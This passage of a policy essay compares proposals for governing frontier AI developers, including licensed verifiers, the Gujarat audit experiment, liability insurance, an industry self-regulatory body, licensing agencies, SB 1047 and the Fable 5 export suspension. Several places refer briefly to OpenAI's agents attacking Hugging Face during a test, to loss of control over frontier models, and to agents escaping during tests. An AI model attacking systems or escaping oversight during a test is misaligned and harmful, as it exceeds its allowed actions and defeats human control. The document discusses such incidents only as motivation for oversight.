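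Participation under the final law is voluntary. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, which gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating verifiers. A verifier may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not decide the case. The agency must also set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Safety staff could use these groups to argue for common testing standards without first persuading their own managers.

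Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. The bill also bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while they are auditing it, according to CalMatters' digest. Auditing firms may not retaliate against employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing. This protection is useful because a junior auditor whose boss softens a finding to keep a client is in much the same position as a safety researcher whose manager wants to release a model.

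| | Must developers take part? | What the outsider checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Very large developers must | Whether safeguards are adequate | Reports to the government; possible emergency order |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers must, from 2028 | Compliance | A yearly audit; fines for violations of the law |
| Connecticut pilot | Apparently not | Standards for certification | Some help in court |
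| California SB 813 | No | Risks, using criteria the state will develop | Evidence in court, but not conclusive |

The FRONTIER Act would also require yearly compliance audits for a wider group of large developers, so a requirement similar to the Illinois audit would remain even if the Act overrode the Illinois law.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

LawAI's main objection to all these schemes is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. A developer could ask several verifiers how they work, hire the most accommodating one and replace it if it became difficult. The pressure on verifiers would be severe in AI because so few companies are large enough to need one under the FRONTIER Act. A verifier that lost a single client might lose a large share of its income.

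The best test of this objection comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the board. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system and left the others in the old one, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor.

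The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not look for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon after the audit. These repeat measurements were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their reports were accurate.

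Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were choosing numbers that let their clients pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard.

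Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants they had been assigned than on the plants that paid them. The same firms behaved differently depending on who paid them and who checked their work, so better training or more honest recruits cannot explain the difference.

The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop relative to the variation between plants. Most of the drop came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the board could shut down serious offenders and tended to save its harshest penalties for them. Truthful audits therefore worked together with a regulator that could punish, and without one they might have improved only the records.

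The experiment is limited evidence for AI. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so it is hard to say how much random assignment, central payment and back-checks each contributed. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from a model. An engineer can test the same chimney again a week later, but Cotra warned that AI evaluators have no settled method to repeat. Two honest verifiers could therefore reach different conclusions, and a back-check could not easily show which was right.

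But verifiers would also report many plain facts that an inspector could recheck, such as whether monitoring was on during a training run, how many days the testers had, how much computing power the safety team received and whether management answered the team's warnings. False reports of these facts would be the AI equivalent of a reading just below the limit.

Congress could bring the FRONTIER Act close to the Gujarat system with fairly small changes. The Under Secretary could assign verifiers at random from those qualified for each type of risk, and pay them from a fee on developers. The bill already charges large developers fees for a federal register. It also lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to validate a verifier's findings. Ordering these assessments at random, without waiting for suspicion, would work much like a back-check. Random assignment would be difficult at first,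 because the field has few qualified evaluators and a developer may need one that knows its systems. Central payment avoids this problem and could begin with the first licence.

### Making insurers carry the risk

LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital, so it has more reason to be strict than a verifier with legal immunity. It could charge a developer more for weak safeguards or refuse to cover one that has none. If no developer could operate without cover, a refusal might stop a release.

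This reduces risk only if the insurer can see the precautions, tell which ones work and adjust the price accordingly, and only if it bears most of the loss. Suppose a developer carries $500 million of cover, and a disaster that would cause $20 billion in damage has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year. A safeguard that halves this chance saves society an expected $100 million a year but saves the insurer only $2.5 million, so the insurer would not offer a large enough discount to persuade the developer to pay, say, $10 million for it.

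Thomas shows that this is a practical problem. Private nuclear insurers together offer only $500 million in cover, while a single airliner carries between $750 million and $2 billion. The nuclear pool could not fully cover a $1 billion property loss, the smallest that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. The US government provides a further layer of cover for nuclear accidents, and the NRC supervises the plants. Thomas thinks insurance works best alongside government regulation.

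Cyber insurance has a mixed record. According to Thomas, insurers failed for decades to make their customers more secure, partly because data on attacks was secret and soon out of date. More recently, they have had some success by requiring well-established measures, such as prompt software updates and two-step login. Thomas concludes that insurance can reduce the worst practices but will not identify the best. Reducing the worst practices may still be valuable for AI. OpenAI lacked monitoring during dangerous tests before the Hugging Face attack, and an insurer would not need advanced science to require it.

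Managers who learned that good test results lowered the premium might give the safety team more staff, but they might also discourage it from recording bad results that the insurer could ask to see. Insurers can often refuse to pay when a customer has hidden important facts, so a company that concealed bad results could lose its payout if someone found out.

### A self-regulatory organisation

Thomas proposes that the AI industry write binding rules under government supervision, as American stockbrokers do. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body to which every US brokerage firm must belong. It writes rules, inspects its more than 3,000 members and can fine or expel them. Brokerage industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Most of FINRA's directors must come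 from outside the industry.

For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join a similar body. Thomas suggests building this body from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes every major frontier lab except xAI. Each member would have a board seat alongside independent directors. The rules could set minimum testing periods and a minimum share of revenue for safety, and the body could suspend a model released in violation of them. Minor updates to tests could take effect at once, but the agency could reverse them.

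This design addresses competition more directly than verifiers do. If every developer had to test a certain type of model for two months, a safety team could ask for that time without making its company fall behind competitors under the same rule. Congress could also exempt the rules from antitrust claims, which now make it risky for developers to agree to wait. Safety staff could join the committees that write the tests, which would give their judgement influence outside their own company. Developers beyond the reach of US law could still move faster.

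The companies could write weak rules for themselves. FINRA's history gives examples of how self-regulation fails. In 1994 a scandal broke over stock dealers who had kept their profit margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes, and the government responded by requiring more outsiders on the governing boards. After Bernie Madoff's fraud, FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. Thomas acknowledges that an AI body with perhaps a dozen powerful members would need strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also argues that a few companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That is true for the public and the agency, but the companies can also watch each other more easily, and a dozen firms can agree on lenient rules more easily than 3,000 can.

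### What an adverse finding would give a safety team

Safety teams can already ask outsiders for a second opinion if management allows it. METR's November finding on Anthropic was public, but Anthropic had no legal duty to respond. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's managers to respond in writing to the verifier's recommendations, then send the government the verifier's opinion on whether the response was adequate. A researcher whose warning appeared in the verifier's report would no longer have to rely on the executives who had dismissed it to pass it on.

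The yearly compliance audit could also help, because the auditor would have to assess whether the senior people responsible for the framework had real power to carry it out. If a company kept moving its head of safety testing to other work, as OpenAI has done, the auditor could ask why and report the answer.

Suppose a researcher tells a verifier that nobody is monitoring a dangerous training run. If the verifier agrees that this invalidates its last report, it has seven days to write a supplemental one. The developer then has a week to reply, and the verifier has another week to judge the reply. The run could be over by then. If the verifier sees an imminent catastrophic risk, it must bring in the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can act at once. But many serious warnings concern a danger that is uncertain or months away, and for those the safety team would gain a written record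 but no power to halt the work.

The bill also covers a broader range of incidents than California's law does. A developer would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, whether or not anyone was hurt. This requirement would almost certainly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Members of the public could also report incidents confidentially, and employees could presumably use the same channel. The Under Secretary must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

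The researcher would gain little legal protection. The developer must let the verifier interview staff, and punishing an employee for taking part might count as obstructing access, but only the federal government or a participating state could sue over that. SB 53 probably would not protect her conversation with the verifier either. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the Illinois law protects employees who raise safety concerns, but a researcher in San Francisco might not be able to rely on it. Congress could close this gap by protecting employees' disclosures to licensed verifiers and giving employees the right to sue.

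A favourable finding could also weaken a safety team. Today, managers who overrule their own experts must take responsibility for the decision. With a licensed verifier's approval, they could tell the board, the public and perhaps a court that an independent organisation had examined the same evidence and found the safeguards adequate. That might be a good reason to go ahead if the verifier was careful, but if the company had chosen it for being lenient, as many of the Gujarat plants probably did, the safety team would be worse off than with no verifier.

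## A public agency that can withhold permission

Under a licensing system, a company may not train or release a model above a certain threshold until a public agency agrees. Nuclear plants and airliners already need this kind of permission. The main difference between licensing and a power to intervene, such as the Commerce Secretary's emergency order in the FRONTIER Act, is that a model without a licence stays unreleased if officials do nothing, whereas a model subject only to emergency orders stays in use until one is issued.

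A licensing requirement also means that a company that wants to delay loses less by doing so. If both labs in the two-lab example need a licence and the agency insists on the longer tests, neither can ship early, and each earns 6 instead of 3. A safety researcher who asks for another month is then asking for something that rivals must do too. The labs could still compete to satisfy the agency fastest, as aircraft makers do, but not by skipping the tests.

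### The 2023 proposal

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for licensing the most capable models. The 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as academics, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They wanted governments to develop safety standards, see inside the companies and enforce the standards. They reserved licensing, their strictest form of enforcement, for activities that might cause large-scale harm and that milder rules could not control, and they thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. The attack on Hugging Face makes it easier to argue that today's models meet that condition, although it caused no known deaths.

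A licence to deploy would work much like the approval of a new drug. The developer would have to show that the model met a set of safety standards, and would keep the licence only while it continued to comply. Anderljung and colleagues feared that a check at deployment might come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use models internally first, and some models may never reach the public. They therefore suggested a possible second licence, for development. To get it, a company might have to protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

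There are precedents for licensing research. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

The government could license either the company or each activity. A company licence would be quicker, since one approval could cover many training runs, but it would give the safety team fewer occasions when management had to wait for the agency's decision. Licensing each model would create more of those occasions but slow development.

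Anderljung and colleagues also sketched how test results might determine whether a model is released. A model with severe risks that nobody could reliably reduce would not be released. If tests found no severe risk but left notable uncertainty, the developer could release the model with close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months, and with limits on who received its weights. GPT-6 Astra might have fallen into this second group, since the testers could not determine whether it was safe. A licensing agency that followed this sketch might therefore have approved Astra's release, with more conditions than OpenAI chose for itself. How much a licence helps a safety team depends on whether the agency treats an inconclusive test as a reason to wait.

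### SB 1047: an oversight body without a veto

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have created a state body to oversee frontier developers but would not have made them wait for its approval. The March 2024 version placed a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

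Before training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out certain dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. It certified its answer to the Division under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out these capabilities had to add safeguards, including a way to shut the model down, and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained. But the developer itself judged whether the risk was unreasonable. The Division reviewed yearly certifications, wrote guidance and advised the attorney general. It could receive a certification made after training as late as 30 days after the model's release.

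In some respects, this version still offered safety staff more than SB 53 does. The threat of perjury would have given executives a personal reason not to certify claims their own experts disputed. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion, the first fine could have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum.

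Amendments first made the Division more independent, then removed it from the bill. An amended text on LegiScan's *Bill Text* page put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, outside the technology department's control. In August 2024 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, removed the Division after complaints about bureaucracy, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Calvin, who worked for one of the groups sponsoring the bill. The August amendments kept the Board, expanded it from five members to nine, and gave the most important duties, including safety guidance and rules for auditors, to an existing state agency.

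The same amendments dropped the penalty of perjury and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* reports that Anthropic had asked for a limit of this kind on lawsuits and that the limit significantly weakened the bill. Even if a safety researcher had proved that her company skipped a required test, the state could not have fined the company until the danger was imminent.

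Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He also objected that it ignored whether a company used its model in high-risk settings. His objection about size has some merit, since better data and methods can make a smaller model dangerous, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. His objection about settings is weaker for the dangers that safety teams now worry about most. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had used the model in a high-risk setting.

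Governor Newsom opens his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He evidently had the industry's importance to California in mind, though this does not prove that he vetoed the bill to protect those companies.

### Proposals for the new Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause development of other advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need the department's approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

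MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve companies that did. A company could not treat these penalties as a routine business expense. But prosecutors and judges may hesitate to dissolve a company with hundreds of millions of users, so a smaller penalty that they would use might deter more.

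The ban could also be hard to apply. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists the ability to accelerate AI research among the bill's criteria for superintelligence. METR found in November that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. If meeting that criterion alone were enough, the bill might outlaw models that companies use today, and the department would face a dispute over almost every frontier developer's products from the start.

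Some of the bill's supporters work at the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games." These endorsements show that some safety staff want a limit their employers cannot waive, though there are too few to show what most safety staff think.

Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, proposes an independent AI safety agency and a ban on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of such self-improvement until federal safeguards exist. The bill would also make it a crime for employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. An engineer whose manager told her to switch off monitoring could then cite the criminal law as a reason to refuse. But an engineer who had disabled a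 safeguard by mistake might be afraid to report it.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Wiener, who won a seat in the House in November, wants independently verified safety standards, fines and whistleblower protection. The table compares how some of these proposals would work if the responsible officials were slow, understaffed or unwilling to act.

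| Proposal | Who decides | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | The developer certifies its own model | Training and release can go ahead |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A new federal department | Advanced development stays paused |
| Khanna's planned bill | Congress and federal regulators set safeguards | Self-improving models stay prohibited |
| Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The system keeps running |

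President Trump could veto any of these bills, even if a Democratic Congress passed it. Crowell & Moring find support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, a much weaker requirement than a licence. Public concern may help the stronger proposals. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

### Who could dismiss the regulators

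A company may try to persuade government officials to dismiss its regulator. Legislators have traditionally guarded against this with staggered terms, separate funding and removal only "for cause," protections that Caputo admires at the Federal Reserve. The usual causes are inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance, so a president could not dismiss a regulator merely over an unwelcome decision.

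Congress can no longer rely on the for-cause rule. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent behind most independent commissions. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who exercises it. An agency exercises that power when it writes binding rules for private parties, decides cases against them or sues them for the government. An AI licensing agency would write such rules and would probably do the other two as well.

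The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but similar protections at dozens of other agencies are now in doubt. The Federal Reserve is the main exception. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to remove. The Congressional Research Service says the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition." *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the *Cook* ruling more narrowly, as a finding that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency would have no such tradition to rely on.

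El-Sayed's independent agency would therefore be less independent than its name suggests. The Sanders–Casar department would not be designed for independence at all if the president could dismiss its secretary at will, as he can in other cabinet departments. The democratic argument for presidential control is that voters can hold a president responsible for a regulator he controls. A president who cared about safety could also dismiss commissioners who had grown too close to the industry. But developers would know that appealing to the White House might help them more than a year of safety testing.

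According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can still require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the president's party, and needs four votes to grant a licence. The president wants to license a model that both opposition members consider unsafe. He can dismiss them, but the remaining three cannot reach four votes until the Senate approves a replacement. Congress would have to apply this rule only to granting permission, because it would be harmful to require four votes to refuse a licence or stop a dangerous training run.

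This protection has a serious drawback. If the Senate refused to confirm anyone, the commission could grant no licences, and pressure to repeal the law would grow each month American companies had to wait.

The Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* may also have implications for civil service protections, which leaves the job security of the agency's technical staff in some doubt. When managers overruled FAA engineers on Boeing's designs, the engineers could at least record their objections without a political appointee being able to fire them at will. If an AI agency's testers lacked that protection, safety staff at the companies would be sending their warnings to people who, much like them, could lose their jobs for objecting.

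A state could still offer stronger protection, because *Slaughter* concerns the president's power over federal officials. California could presumably give members of a state AI board fixed terms and allow their removal only for cause, unless Congress barred states from regulating frontier developers.

### The 18-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already withheld permission for a frontier model without a licensing law. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends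 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that the letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries and a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology. The essay questions whether either was enough. Users receive Fable's answers but never see the model's weights or code, and the department had previously said that potential access alone does not count as releasing technology. Rozenshtein considers the legal framework plausible at first sight, but he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators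 thought existing law did not cover it.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone operate a cyberweapon. By his account, Anthropic refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety." Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the technique revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the concern, and the government had supplied only verbal evidence.

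On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence. This ended an 18-day standoff, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The German broadcaster DW reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them before they caused trouble.

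The suspension is good evidence that a government can stop a leading model quickly. Anthropic complied the same day, although it disagreed with the order and the legal basis was doubtful. Like Millstone's owner, the company then had a strong reason to accept conditions, because it lost business every day the order stayed in force.

The order was a poor model for protecting a safety team. It set no published standard that staff could have used to argue for more testing before the launch. It also shut out Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that such a control could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The order did not bind rivals equally either, as the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked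 OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but a request is much milder than an order to withdraw a product already on sale.

Politics made the order harder to trust. The administration had earlier tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk," and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export control as vindication of the Pentagon's break with the company. The government may still have acted on a sincere security concern. But employees have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses if they believe officials will use a report to punish a company the officials dislike.

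Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Rozenshtein likewise wants Congress to set standards and a procedure if the federal government intends to switch models on and off. A licensing law could require the agency to explain its decisions in writing and apply the same tests to every covered developer, which would make it harder to single out one company.

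### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Applicants would press any licensing agency to decide quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this pressure formally since 1992, when Congress let it collect fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the FDA's drug-review deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning (the FDA's most serious kind), and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug.

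The first estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons. FDA staff replied that the data contained errors and that the agency's own analysis did not support the conclusion. The researchers corrected their data and maintained that the link was real, and in 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again reported more safety problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. Some of the same pattern could arise without haste, since drugs with unclear evidence may both take longer to review and cause more safety problems later.

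Even with these doubts, the study is a warning about how to fund an AI agency and schedule its reviews. Fees from developers would protect the agency from budget cuts by Congress, but the developers could ask for faster decisions in exchange, as the drug companies did. AI reviews would probably face more time pressure than drug reviews, because a model can lose its lead within months.

A deadline would do less damage if missing it did not count as approval and the agency could extend it by publishing a reason. The agency could also start its review during training, so that the last weeks before a launch mattered less. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long a system takes to build and how long it takes to check. If building times fell while checking times stayed the same, the public could see that the agency was being rushed before an accident revealed it. They also point to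 stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move by an amount fixed in advance. An AI agency could likewise decide which test results would stop a review before any company was waiting for the answer.

### Capture and scarce expertise

A licensing agency captured by the companies it regulates could be worse for a safety team than no agency, since managers could answer every internal objection by pointing to the licence. Anderljung and colleagues link capture to a lack of expertise, because an agency that knows less than the companies has to rely on what they tell it and may come to share their view of the risks. They suggest guarding against capture by consulting many interest groups, using independent experts, rotating the agency's staff, and making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they regulated.

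Some of these remedies conflict with the need for expertise. The NRC has lengthened its inspectors' stays at nuclear plants because it could not fill the posts. An AI agency would have an even smaller pool of candidates and would compete with much higher private salaries, so a long ban on returning to industry could deter the people it needed most. Paying former officials during a waiting period might work better than shortening it.

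The scarcity of experts is also a weaker objection to licensing than to other kinds of regulation. An agency that grants licences can ask for more evidence if the developer's case for safety is unconvincing. It does not have to prove that the model is dangerous, whereas the NRC had to prove that the reactor at Davis-Besse was. Judging a safety case still takes skill, but the company has to do most of the work. The agency could also hire outside evaluators to repeat the tests and still make the final decision.

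The developer's own safety staff could fill many of the remaining gaps. If the agency had the right to interview them without managers present, it would learn which tests gave ambiguous results and which experiments nobody had time to run. A licensing law could also require applications to include any written dissent from the safety team. Management could still argue that the dissenters were wrong, but it would have to persuade the agency.

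### Incumbents and newcomers

Licensing can protect large companies from competition. Suppose an application costs $20 million in staff time and testing. That is about 0.03 percent of yearly revenue for a company with $65 billion in revenue, but 20 percent for one with $100 million. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they propose subsidies for smaller developers. Some readers will find this less reassuring because several contributors worked for established companies.

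A high threshold is the more dependable solution, because most small companies would then need no licence. SB 1047's final version also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing power to adapt an existing model. But a newcomer that reached the frontier would have to pay the full cost of licensing just as it became a serious competitor. Lawmakers could base fees on revenue and publish standard tests, though a small developer's model can still be dangerous.

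This objection also matters to safety staff. If licensing left only two or three frontier developers, a researcher who lost her job for raising a concern would have few other places to work. A licensing law without protection against retaliation could therefore make safety researchers more dependent on their employers.

### Rivals beyond the agency's reach

A licensing requirement can apply to foreign companies that want to sell in the country, as the EU's rules do. It cannot delay a foreign developer's release in other countries, and it does little to control a model that anyone can download. If downloadable models stayed about four months behind the leading American ones and a review took six months, a comparable downloadable model could be available about two months before the licensed one. The safety team would get its extra tests, but people who wanted the dangerous capability could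 already have it.

The agency could reduce this problem by keeping reviews shorter than the gap and focusing on dangers that do not depend on public access, such as agents escaping during a test. The gap might also grow if the leaders slowed down. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek train their models on answers from Anthropic's models. To the extent that followers learn this way, they need the leaders' new models to catch up. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and a capable follower might take the lead.

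The Sanders–Casar bill would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other inspect their missile sites, so even hostile governments can sometimes verify each other's compliance. But missiles are easier to count than training runs, and Dario Amodei, who supports a slower pace, considers the more ambitious forms of global agreement unlikely.

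Governments may also not want their own companies to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a government can depend on the companies it regulates for operations, investments and tax revenue. Officials who believe their country is in a race have the same reason as a chief executive to approve a doubtful model. An agency can therefore remove commercial pressure from a safety team's employer and still be under national pressure itself. In the Fable dispute, Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

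The courts may not correct an agency that is too lenient. A company that is refused a licence has a financial reason to sue, but the people endangered by a bad approval may not know about it or may have no right to challenge it. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons for granting licences as well as refusing them, and let an independent public advocate appeal. Without such an appeal, a safety researcher who thought the agency had wrongly approved her employer's model could do little except report her concern to the same agency.
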